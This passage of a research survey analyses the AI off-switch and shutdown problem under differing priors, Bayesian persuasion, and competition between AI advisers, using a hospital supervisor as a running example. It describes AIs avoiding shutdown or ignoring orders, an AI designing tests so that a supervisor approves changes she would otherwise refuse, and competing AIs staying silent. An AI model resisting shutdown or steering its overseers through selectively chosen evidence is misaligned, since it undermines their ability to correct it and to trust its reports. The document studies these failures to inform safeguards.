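*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) varies what the human and the AI each know. Each sees only part of the state, but both are rational, have the same payoffs and start from the same prior. The AI can always defer without losing anything if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, but it never needs to defer if it is the better informed of the two.

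In between, the AI may do better by acting alone. In one example, the AI has some code for deleting files, and only it knows whether the code is legacy or modern. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

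If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The human can now infer that the code is modern whenever the AI waits, so she refuses only when it would crash her computer.

Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI asks the human before running either type of code when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the AI runs one type without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send more messages can also reduce deference.

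In all these examples, the AI avoids shutdown because doing so raises the expected payoff for both players. With different priors, each player calculates its own expected payoff, and the rule that the better-informed side should decide no longer holds. In the hospital records example, the supervisor knew everything the AI knew, but the AI still preferred not to wait. Garber and colleagues list different priors as a question for future research.

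### When the AI's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI with an error in its reward function. A risky plan is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe plan is always worth 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the human knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the AI believes the risky plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. It then chooses the risky plan whatever the human orders. In the 5% of cases where the AI has this error and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she can gain from the other 95%. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to shut down when it is pressed.

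This AI is uncertain about θ, as the off-switch argument requires, but it doesn't consider the possibility of a sign error. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. We can work out how wrong it would have to be. Suppose the AI has the correct reward function and, in line with Carey's model, assumes that 1% of the human's orders are random. An order to choose the safe plan is then 199 times as likely if θ is 1 as if θ is 0. The AI will ignore the order only if its prior probability for θ = 1 is below about 1 in 10,000. So the AI needs an extreme prior to ignore a human who knows the answer. In the hospital, a gap between 0.9 and 0.3 was enough because the supervisor's order gave the AI no information about the move.

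A less extreme prior can also keep the human from correcting the robot if her actions are ambiguous. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a human and a robot who are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. The shape she wants needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone expects her to place a block at the side with probability 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second. Her move can therefore at most double the robot's odds that she wants the first. If the robot was initially more than 2/3 confident that she wanted the second, nothing she does can stop it from finishing that shape.

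The proposed solution is a robot that treats the human's move as a deliberate signal. She would have put the block on top if she had wanted the other shape, so when she puts it at the side, the robot can tell which shape she wants, whatever it believed before. The experiment varies the robot's starting belief and its model of the human. The human knows the goal throughout, so this doesn't solve the problem of a human who must rely on her own prior.

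Differences in belief can also cause conflict between AIs. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) points out that two AIs may both want what the human wants and still disagree about what that is. Its calculations vary how sure the AIs are about which game they are playing and how rational they think the human is. In some cases an AI becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

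### Making deference an objective

Carey also tried giving the AI a fixed rule to obey shutdown orders. The human could then earn 0.9 on average, but only if the AI couldn't avoid the states in which the shutdown button worked. A large reward for shutting down didn't solve the problem, because even an AI with the correct reward function would then choose to shut down.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a more careful version of this idea. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it refused to shut down, and receives that amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus for accepting. In the hospital case, it would get 8 for refusing and 8 plus the bonus for accepting. Its prior changes both rewards equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger. In one simple grid-world test, an agent trained this way accepted shutdown 89% of the time, compared with 9% for an agent that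 just got a large reward for shutting down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate scores: for deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The AI maximizes their weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ in that order. Waiting for approval earns +1 on the deference score, while acting without approval or switching itself off earns −1. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the other scores could make up for failing to defer.

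If no payoff is larger than 10, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Our AI expects to gain 8 in usefulness by moving the records without asking, but it would lose 2 × 43 = 86 on deference. So it waits, and would wait even if it were certain the supervisor was wrong. The theorem holds whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes, so it doesn't depend on a common prior.

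Priors do affect other parts of the result. The AI uses its own beliefs to judge whether an action would disable the off switch, so an AI that was wrong about how the switch worked could break it without lowering its expected score. More importantly, Nayebi proves that an AI that defers is not necessarily beneficial, and vice versa. Nayebi adds that deference does the human no harm on average if she stops every action that is worse than shutdown given what she knows, and if shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

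The proof calculates these expectations from one distribution. Suppose the supervisor thinks the move has a 90% chance of success, but only 30% of such moves succeed. She approves it and loses 4 on average. The AI might have known the correct probability, but it would still have waited for her decision. The guarantee of benefit holds under her own prior, since she never approves anything she expects to do harm, but it fails under the true frequencies.

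Developers may also fail to train an AI to have these scores. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in what the AI learns, but this result assumes that the errors are small in every possible situation. A reversed sign on the deference score, like the one in Carey's example, would violate this assumption.

Deference also leads to worse outcomes when the AI is right, so some researchers would limit it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an AI to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in others. But if those circumstances depend on disputed facts, the original problem returns. For example, if the hospital AI were allowed to ignore shutdown orders when stopping would endanger patients, it would judge that danger by its own prior.

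An AI with Nayebi's five scores can't act without the supervisor's approval, and it loses points if it lies to her. But it still expects to score higher if she approves. The truthfulness score measures only whether each statement is true, so the AI can try to influence her decision by choosing which true things to tell her.

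## How far can an AI steer a human by choosing the evidence?

Suppose the hospital AI wants the supervisor to approve a software change and designs the test she will use to judge it. She knows how the test works, sees the true result and updates by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that whoever designs the test can still change such a person's decisions, often by a lot. The paper's model gives both players the same prior, so she loses nothing on average by using the result. If their priors differ, she can lose on average, even though she expects not to.

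### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, but must report the full outcome.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then thinks each of these 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict if we assume that she does what the prosecutor wants when she is indifferent. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that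 the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

An investigation of this kind is an experiment, meaning a rule, fixed in advance, for how likely each message is in each state. The only limit Bayes' rule puts on how an experiment can change the judge's beliefs is that her average posterior must equal her prior. Here, her posterior is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to her prior of 30%. Since she convicts only when her posterior is at least 50%, no experiment could get her to convict more than 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time.

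The prosecutor has to commit to the experiment before seeing the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to clinical trials, which must be registered before patients enroll. They prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so their model gives an upper limit on persuasion. The model fits an AI that proposes a test whose design and output the supervisor can see better than it fits an AI that already holds evidence and decides what to release.

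### What a common prior protects

If the judge ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. If she listens, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions instead of none, while the judge is right just as often as before.

In general, a receiver who knows the experiment never does worse on average than she would by ignoring it. Let *m* be a message, *a* an action and *u* her payoff. Then

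Σ*<sub>m</sub>* P(*m*) max*<sub>a</sub>* E[*u*(*a*) | *m*] ≥ max*<sub>a</sub>* E[*u*(*a*)]

The left side is her expected payoff if she chooses the best action after each message, and the right side is her expected payoff if she chooses one action in advance. She could take that same action after every message, so the left side can't be smaller than the right.

Every probability in this argument is the receiver's own, so the inequality holds under her prior whatever the sender believes or wants. Under a different prior, the action she takes after a message may not be the best one, and the left side can fall below the right. With a common prior, the sender also expects her to lose nothing. If that prior is accurate, she won't actually lose in the long run.

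### Persuasion with different priors

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) dropped the assumption that players share a prior. In their model, each player knows the other's prior, and both priors give every state nonzero probability. The players agree on how likely each message is in each state. Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is right.

They show that we can work out one player's posterior from the other's without knowing what the experiment was. For the supervisor (*S*) and the AI (*A*), let *r* be the prior ratio, which is her prior for a state divided by the AI's. If the AI's posterior is *q<sub>A</sub>*, hers is

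*q<sub>S</sub>*(state) = *q<sub>A</sub>*(state) × *r*(state) ÷ Σ *q<sub>A</sub>*(state′) × *r*(state′)

where the sum covers all the states. When the supervisor started at a 10% probability of harm and the AI at 1%, the prior ratio was 10 for harm and 0.9/0.99, or 0.909, for safety. After the failed test, the AI's posterior was 1/12 for harm and 11/12 for safety. Multiplying each by its ratio gives 0.833 in both cases, so her posterior is 50%.

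Different priors make the two players disagree about how likely each result is, and the sender can exploit this. They don't give the sender new ways to combine the players' beliefs, because the formula is the same for every experiment.

Alonso and Câmara illustrate it with a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy. The policy's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects.

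| Value of the policy | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat expects the value to be 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1. The politician therefore doesn't want to reveal the true value, because she expects that would lower his effort to 1.1 on average. Instead, she can run a pilot study that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. He gives the second result a probability of 60%, so he still expects his effort to average 1.7. The politician gives it 90%, so she expects an average of 1.8. If they shared a prior, she would expect no study to change his average effort.

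This example is typical. Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender gains from some experiment for almost every pair of priors, under four conditions:

- The receiver's action depends only on what he expects some quantity to be, and changes smoothly with that expectation, as the bureaucrat's effort does.
- The sender's payoff changes smoothly with that action.
- For almost every prior the receiver might have, a small change in his action would affect the sender's payoff in at least one state.
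- There are at least three states.

A graph with one point for each state shows why the number of states matters. A point's horizontal position is the value of the state, and its height is the sender's prior divided by the receiver's, multiplied by how much the sender would gain in that state from a slightly higher action. The sender benefits from persuasion unless the points lie on a straight line that is horizontal or slopes down. Two points always lie on a straight line, which will often slope down, but three do so only by coincidence. The politician's points have heights of 8.5, 0.25 and 0.1, which fall but not in a straight line.

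With only two states, any message that makes one player think harm is more likely has the same effect on the other. If the sender always wants the receiver's belief to move in the opposite direction from its own, no experiment helps the sender, whatever their priors.

The theorem may explain a puzzle about lobbying. In a model with a common prior, Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a lobbyist should pay either for a study that reveals everything or for no study. In practice, industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry that funded it. Alonso and Câmara suggest that lobbyists and politicians have different priors, in which case a partly informative study is often best for the lobbyist.

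### A test that misses one kind of harm

Alonso and Câmara's theorem doesn't cover the supervisor, because her decision switches from refusal to approval at a threshold instead of changing smoothly. An AI can often persuade someone who faces a yes-or-no choice, as the prosecutor did, even if the two share a prior. In the following example, the difference in priors determines whether persuasion harms the supervisor.

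Suppose a change can be safe, corrupt patients' records (harm A) or crash the network (harm B). This time, the supervisor gets 1 for approving a safe change, −1 for approving a harmful one and 0 for refusing, so the supervisor approves if the probability of safety is at least 50%. The AI wants approval whether or not the change is safe. The last column describes the AI's best test.

| State | Supervisor's prior | AI's prior | Chance of passing the test |
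|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Harm A | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Harm B | 30% | 10% | 33% |

Without a test, the supervisor would refuse. She will approve changes that pass only if, by her prior, the harmful ones among them are no more common than the safe ones. So if *x* is the share of A cases that pass and *y* the share of B cases, the AI must choose a test that satisfies

0.3*x* + 0.3*y* ≤ 0.4

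Within that limit, the AI maximizes 0.4 + 0.5*x* + 0.1*y*, the probability of approval under its own prior. Passing a case of A uses as much of the limit as passing a case of B, but the AI thinks A is five times as common. It therefore passes every case of A, which uses 0.3 of the 0.4, and a third of the B cases, which uses the rest.

Under the supervisor's prior, 80% of changes pass and half of those are safe, so her expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the same as from refusing everything. Under the AI's prior, 93.3% pass and 43% of those are safe, so her expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.533 = −0.133. The AI therefore expects she would do better to refuse every change.

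If the players had shared either prior, the human would have approved 80% of the time under the AI's best test, and her expected payoff would have been 0. They disagree only about which kind of harm is more likely, and her expected loss comes entirely from that disagreement. Comparing their overall estimates of safety would not reveal it, because both are 40%.

The protection holds under the supervisor's prior but not under the AI's. Her actual result depends on the true frequencies. If 40% of changes are safe, she loses on average when more than 30% of all changes cause harm A, and gains when fewer do. An AI with better records of past failures than she has could have the more accurate prior, and then her actual losses would be close to what the AI expects.

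Even an AI that wanted her to do badly could offer her a test that she would welcome. One such test catches every case of B and no case of A. By her prior, 70% of changes pass, 57% of those are safe, and she gains 0.1 on average. By the AI's prior, 90% pass, 44% of those are safe, and she loses 0.1 on average. The test works like a bet that each expects to win. Alonso and Câmara found that, under their conditions, a sender whose payoff is exactly the opposite of the receiver's still almost always gains by providing some information. With a common prior, it would provide none, since any useful information would help the receiver.

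In Alonso and Câmara's model, the supervisor learns nothing from the AI's choice of test, because the AI has no private information. But if she thinks the AI's prior reflects data on real networks, its choice of a test that can't detect harm A gives her reason to suspect that harm A is common. When a change passes the AI's best test, she is exactly indifferent between approving and refusing it, so if she gave the AI's prior even 1% weight alongside her own, she would refuse every change that passed. The AI would then need a more informative test.

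### When the human ignores a correlation

People often struggle to think about how two uncertain facts are related. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study a receiver who knows how likely each fact is but treats the two as independent. The sender has the correct prior, so the priors differ because of the receiver's mistake.

In one example, a consultant advises a company on whether to continue a project. The company wants to continue only if the project is profitable, and the consultant wants it to continue only if the project is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 when the decision is right by its own standard.

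| State | Correct prior | Company's mistaken prior |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable, loss-making | 50% | 45.5% |
| Unsustainable, profitable | 15% | 19.5% |
| Sustainable, loss-making | 20% | 24.5% |
| Sustainable, profitable | 15% | 10.5% |

Without advice, the company would cancel the project and be right 70% of the time. If the company knew the correct prior, the consultant's best scheme would leave that figure at 70%. The company's mistaken prior makes it more suspicious, because it underestimates how often both parties want the same decision. To remain persuasive, the consultant has to recommend continuing 72% of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable, up from 33%. The mistake therefore helps the company, which is then right 75.8% of the time.

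Senkov and Kerman prove that the mistake never harms the receiver, and may help, when it makes the states where interests agree seem less likely than they are. A mistake that makes those states seem more likely never helps the receiver and can do harm.

With different numbers, ignoring the correlation harms the company. Suppose the correct probabilities, in the order of the table, are 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, but the company ignores the correlation and believes they are 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. The consultant's best scheme would be to recommend continuing every project that is both sustainable and profitable, and two thirds of those that are sustainable but loss-making. By its own prior, the company would expect to be right 60% of the time, the same as if it cancelled everything. It would actually be right only 43% of the time.

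In this version, the company knows how common profitable projects are and understands exactly how the consultant makes recommendations, but it would still do much better to ignore the consultant's advice. A supervisor could be in the same position if she had good statistics on safety and on cost but not on how the two are related.

### How much can a misaligned AI help?

The inequality for the receiver sets a minimum for her payoff under her own prior. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) prove a maximum for it in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, the world is a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1. The human gets a point for each bit she guesses correctly. The AI can see the bits, and gets a point for each one she guesses to be 1. For example, the bits could represent *n* software changes, where 1 means safe. The human is then a supervisor who wants to judge each change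 correctly, while the AI wants her to approve as many as possible.

Let *R*₀ be the number of correct verdicts she expects using only the prior, and *R* the number she expects when the AI uses one of its own optimal schemes. Yachbes and Tardos prove that *R* is at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2, and therefore at most 1.5*R*₀. If several schemes are equally good for the AI, both bounds hold even for the one that helps her most.

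She gains nothing if the safety of each change is independent of the others, because the AI can then treat each one as the prosecutor treated a defendant. If the prior is close to independent, she gains little. The gain is at most a factor of 1 + 2η if the true prior gives every combination of safe and unsafe changes at least 1 − η times the probability it would have if the changes were independent and each kept its own probability of being safe. For η = 0.1, the gain is at most 20%.

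Correlations between the changes can make an AI's self-interested advice more useful. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six changes in which the supervisor expects 3.1 correct verdicts without the AI and 3.9 with it, a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the AI's messages leaves her with two equally likely possibilities, 100101 and 100110. She then knows which of the first four changes are safe. She approves both of the last two, only one of which is safe, and so gets five of the six verdicts right. The AI has to tell her about the first four to create doubt about the others. The best possible bound therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

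The proof combines three facts. Let *P* be the expected number of safe changes, *V* the number of approvals the AI expects, and *M* the number of approvals it could get if it could persuade the human about each change separately.

1. For any change, add 1 if her verdict is right and 1 if she approves. The total is at most 1 if the change is harmful and at most 2 if it is safe. Averaging over all the states gives *R* + *V* ≤ *n* + *P*.
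2. The AI can always get at least (*M* + *P*)/2 approvals. It draws a second string at random from the prior and tells her that the truth is either the real string or the random one, without saying which. She considers them equally likely, so she approves every change that is safe in at least one of them.
3. Her payoff from the prior alone is *R*₀ = *n* + *P* − *M*. Substituting this and the second fact into the first gives the bound.

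The common prior matters in the first two steps. The inequality in step 1 holds under any single prior, but it adds the human's payoff to the AI's. If their priors differ, her expected payoff uses one prior and the approvals the AI maximizes use the other, so we can't add them this way.

In step 2, she considers the two strings equally likely only if her prior is the one from which the AI drew the random string. Suppose the AI drew it from its own prior instead, and her prior ratio is three times as high for one string as for the other. She would then think the first string was 75% likely and follow only that one. The AI could avoid this by drawing from her prior, but then the formula would no longer give its expected number of approvals.

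Without a common prior, the proof no longer establishes the factor of 3/2. Under the supervisor's own prior, her gain is still at most a factor of 2, since she can expect to get at least half the verdicts right by herself and at best she gets all of them right. Under any other prior, even the minimum may fail, as it did with the test that missed harm A.

### An AI that shares the human's values

In all these cases, the AI has aims of its own. An AI that shares the supervisor's values has less reason to distort the evidence, even if its prior is different. If it can show her the true state, it will, because her prior no longer affects her decision once she knows the truth.

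However, a single test may not reveal the truth. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) studies a sender who can release only a little evidence at a time while the receiver keeps making decisions. If the evidence comes slowly enough, a sender who differs from the receiver only in its prior will never reveal everything.

The first hospital example shows why. Approving a harmful change loses 4, and the supervisor's prior probability of harm is 10%, while the AI's is 1%. If the change fails its test, she will block it, although the AI would still prefer to approve it. The table gives the expected payoff from her decision under each prior.

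| | No test | One test | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's prior | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| AI's prior | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The AI would most like the human to know the truth, but it would rather run no test than just one, because it expects that most failures will be false alarms and that she will overreact to them. Under her own prior, however, she would benefit from the test.

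If the tests came one at a time, the AI would have to weigh a period of decisions it considered wrong against the benefit of the supervisor eventually knowing the truth. Escudé and Sinander's earlier draft, *Slow persuasion* (2019), proves that a patient enough sender reveals everything, whatever the priors, as long as information is useful for the goals the sender and receiver share. For a given degree of patience, they find that the sender's expected payoff falls as the priors move further apart. They conclude that contracts that give an organization's members the same preferences may not be enough to make them produce information. Similarly, an AI with the right values might still decide not to run a safety test because it expected the supervisor to draw the wrong conclusion.

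### When the AI doesn't know the human's prior

The most persuasive schemes are fragile when the receiver has a yes-or-no choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best experiment typically leaves her just indifferent, as it left the judge. If she were more convinced than necessary, the sender could have produced the same favourable evidence in more of the unfavourable cases. This indifference means the scheme can fail if the sender is slightly wrong about her prior.

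Suppose the judge's prior is 29% instead of 30%. Even when the investigation points to guilt, her posterior is only 48.8%, so she acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero. In the example with two kinds of harm, suppose the supervisor's prior for safety is 39%, with 30.5% for each kind of harm. A change that passes then has only a 49% chance of being safe, so she refuses every change.

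Errors about the receiver's prior matter less when the receiver's response is gradual. If a bureaucrat's prior differs slightly from what the politician thought, the bureaucrat will put in slightly more or less effort than expected. Alonso and Câmara show that, in such cases, an experiment that helps the sender when the receiver holds one prior also helps when the receiver holds a prior close to it.

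When the receiver faces a yes-or-no decision, a sender who is unsure of the receiver's prior can leave a margin for error. To convince any judge whose prior was at least 25%, the prosecutor would need an investigation that pointed to guilt for at most a third of innocent defendants. The prosecutor would then expect to convict 53% of defendants, down from 60%. A judge whose prior was 30% would be right 77% of the time, up from 70%, so she benefits from the prosecutor's uncertainty about her prior.

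*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) works out the best scheme for a sender who knows only a minimum probability that the receiver gives to each state, and who plans for the worst prior the receiver could have. In the usual model with a common prior, the sender recommends approval in every state above some threshold and never below it. A sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior recommends approval in more states, but with lower probability.

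An early version, *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs* (Kosterina, 2017), gives a formula for a drug company that wants a regulator's approval. Suppose safety runs from 10 to 100, and the regulator approves if she expects at least 50. The company knows only that she gives a probability of at least 20% to a safety level of 80 or more. Its best scheme always recommends a drug whose safety is above 50. For a drug with a lower safety level, *s*, the probability of a recommendation is

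(0.2 × 30) ÷ (0.8 × (50 − *s*)) = 7.5 ÷ (50 − *s*)

or 1 if that is smaller. A drug at 40 gets a recommendation 75% of the time and a drug at 10 gets one 19% of the time. If the regulator gave an 80% probability to any one of these lower levels and 20% to a level of 80, a recommendation would never reduce her expectation below 50. She would therefore always follow it.

If the company knew the regulator's prior and held the same one, the least safe drugs would never get approval. When the company is uncertain about the regulator's prior, they sometimes do, so an uncertain sender can cause worse individual mistakes even if it does less damage on average. Kosterina finds that making the sender more ignorant of the receiver's prior can help or hurt the receiver, but that the receiver always prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows her prior exactly.

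A supervisor could not keep her prior secret from an AI she worked with for months, because each approval or refusal would reveal something about it. Agreement protocols would reveal it faster, since they require her to announce her estimates. Knowing those estimates helps an AI that shares her aims interpret what she says, but it also lets an AI that seeks only her approval design a test she will just barely accept.

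## Does competition between AI systems protect the human?

A supervisor who suspects that an AI designed its test to win her approval can consult a second AI with different aims. If the first leaves out a fact that matters to her, the second may have an incentive to report it. Several theorems show that such competition can serve her just as well as an AI that shares her aims would. They assume that everyone has the same prior, and the guarantee of the best known one can fail when the AIs disagree about something that makes no difference to her.

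### Persuasion with several senders

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the model of the prosecutor and the judge to several senders. Each sender chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees all the results before she acts. The players share a prior, experiments cost nothing, and a sender can choose any experiment, including one whose result is correlated with the other senders' results.

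In this model, a sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no sender would gain by revealing more. We can test this by checking, for each belief the receiver might end up with, whether any one sender would gain from giving her more evidence.

With two or more senders, full revelation is always an equilibrium, because no sender can change what the receiver learns by withholding information while another reveals everything. This is true even if all the senders would prefer the receiver to know nothing. Adding a sender to a group of two or more can eliminate other equilibria but never this one. However, if one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) also finds that when senders have a limited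 choice of experiments, competition has an ambiguous effect on how much the receiver learns.

### A market of misaligned AIs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. Each AI commits to a conversation rule, which determines how it will reply at every point, much as a developer fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The human sees the rules, talks to all the AIs, and then acts. She may know things the AIs don't, but the AIs all have the same information.

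No single AI has to share her aims. The theorem requires only that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to hers. If *u*(*a*, *y*) is her payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*) is the payoff of AI number *i*, there must be weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

|Σ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

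The convex hull of the AIs' payoffs is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose several drug companies each sponsor a medical AI that aims to get patients well but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Any sale one company gains comes from another, so the biases cancel in the average, leaving only the doctor's aim of getting patients well.

The theorem compares the human's expected payoff with *V*, the payoff she would expect from a single AI that shared her aims completely. If such an AI could tell her which action is best, her expected payoff is at least *V* − 2ε in every equilibrium.

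1. Take any equilibrium and suppose one AI switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. The human could ignore all the other AIs, so she now expects at least *V*.
2. The switch teaches her the best action, and she takes it whoever taught it to her. The result is therefore the same whichever AI switches.
3. In an equilibrium, no AI gains by switching. So for each AI, E<sub>switch</sub>[*U<sub>i</sub>*] ≤ E<sub>equilibrium</sub>[*U<sub>i</sub>*].
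4. Multiply each of these inequalities by *w<sub>i</sub>* and add them up. This gives E<sub>switch</sub>[Σ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*] ≤ E<sub>equilibrium</sub>[Σ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*].
5. On each side, the weighted sum is within ε of *u* − *c*. The constant cancels, which leaves *V* − ε ≤ E<sub>equilibrium</sub>[*u*] + ε.

Step 4 needs a common prior. Each AI uses its own expectation to decide whether to switch, so the inequalities in step 3 may come from different distributions. We can move the sum inside a single expectation only if those distributions are the same. Collina and colleagues ensure this by assuming a "commonly known prior distribution" over the state and everyone's information. With three or more AIs, a common prior also helps justify the assumption that they reach a Nash equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger showed.

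Competition is essential to protecting the human. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a defence attorney whose payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other and chooses the experiment that would be best for him if he were the only lawyer, the judge's expected payoff is 5/3. She would get the same by convicting every defendant without hearing either lawyer, and would get 2 with full information.

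A second theorem covers cases where even a perfectly aligned AI could tell her only roughly how good each action is. She has to report her expectations honestly in every round and choose partly at random between options that seem about equally good. The theorem relies on Aaronson's bound on reaching agreement, so each AI must also share a prior with her. It is also far from practical, since with two possible actions and a 10% chance of failure, the formula requires about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the error in her estimates down to 0.1.

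### Do real models' aims average out?

Collina and colleagues tested whether an average of several models can match a person better than any one model does. They asked GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 moral scenarios using a prompt that stood in for the human, then used 100 rephrasings of that prompt as the AIs. The best weighted average had an error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. With real people's film ratings, it was about 71% lower, but an unweighted average did worse than the best single AI. Weighted averages of nine language models also came closer to individual Americans' survey answers than any single model did.

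These results are encouraging but don't establish the condition in the theorem. We should expect rephrasings of a prompt, as used in the first test, to average out to something like the original. All three tests also measure the mean squared error, whereas ε is defined by the largest error over all actions and states. With two actions, 100 states and payoffs between 0 and 1, about 450 AIs would bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability if each AI's payoffs were independent, unbiased estimates of hers. Real models share much of their training data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

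In computed equilibria for small markets of up to six AIs, the human's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, and in most cases going from one AI to two raised it considerably. The AIs in all these experiments have different goals but the same beliefs.

### Two AIs that both stay silent

The following example is not from the paper, but it meets the paper's condition exactly, with ε = 0. Two vendors' AIs advise the hospital supervisor on a software change. If the change is safe, approving it will also move some business from one vendor to the other. The AIs can find out whether the change is harmful, but not which vendor would gain. Refusing pays everyone 0, and approving has these payoffs:

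| State | Supervisor's payoff | First AI's payoff | Second AI's payoff | First AI's prior | Second AI's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₀: harmful | −1 | −1 | −1 | 60% | 60% |
| *y*₁: safe, first vendor gains | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4% | 36% |
| *y*₂: safe, second vendor gains | 1 | −1 | 3 | 36% | 4% |

In every state, the supervisor's payoff is the average of the AIs' payoffs. She also gives *y*₀ a probability of 60%. If neither AI tells her anything, she expects −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 from approving, so she refuses and gets 0. If she knew which changes were safe, she would approve only those and expect 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees her 0.4.

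Suppose the first AI learns that the change is safe. It gives *y*₁ a probability of only 0.1, so it expects 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 from approval. The second AI gives *y*₁ a probability of 0.9 and also expects −0.6. Before looking, each AI expects to lose 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 by revealing what it finds. Revealing its findings more selectively wouldn't help, because each AI expects to lose from approval whether the change is harmful or safe. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and the supervisor gets 0.

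This couldn't happen with a common prior. If both AIs gave *y*₁ a probability of *q* once they knew the change was safe, the first would expect 4*q* − 1 from approval and the second 3 − 4*q*. These payoffs add up to 2, so at least one AI would expect 1 or more and would speak.

The transfer of business is like a bet that both sides expect to lose. Each AI thinks its own vendor will probably lose the business, and expects the transfer to leave it 1.6 worse off, which outweighs the 1 it gains from a safe change. If each were equally confident that its own vendor would win, both would want to speak. So different priors don't always make competition fail, but they remove the assurance that it will work. Here the AIs disagree only about which vendor will gain, and the supervisor has no stake in that.

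The same game also has an equilibrium in which both AIs reveal everything, since neither can keep the human uninformed if the other reveals everything. But the theorem covers every equilibrium, and both AIs prefer the one in which they stay silent, where they get 0 instead of −0.24.

The AIs' silence also depends on what they can find out. If they could tell *y*₁ from *y*₂, the first AI would gain by revealing *y*₁ and the second by revealing *y*₂. The supervisor would then get her 0.4 in every equilibrium, whatever the AIs' priors were.

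### Repairing the condition

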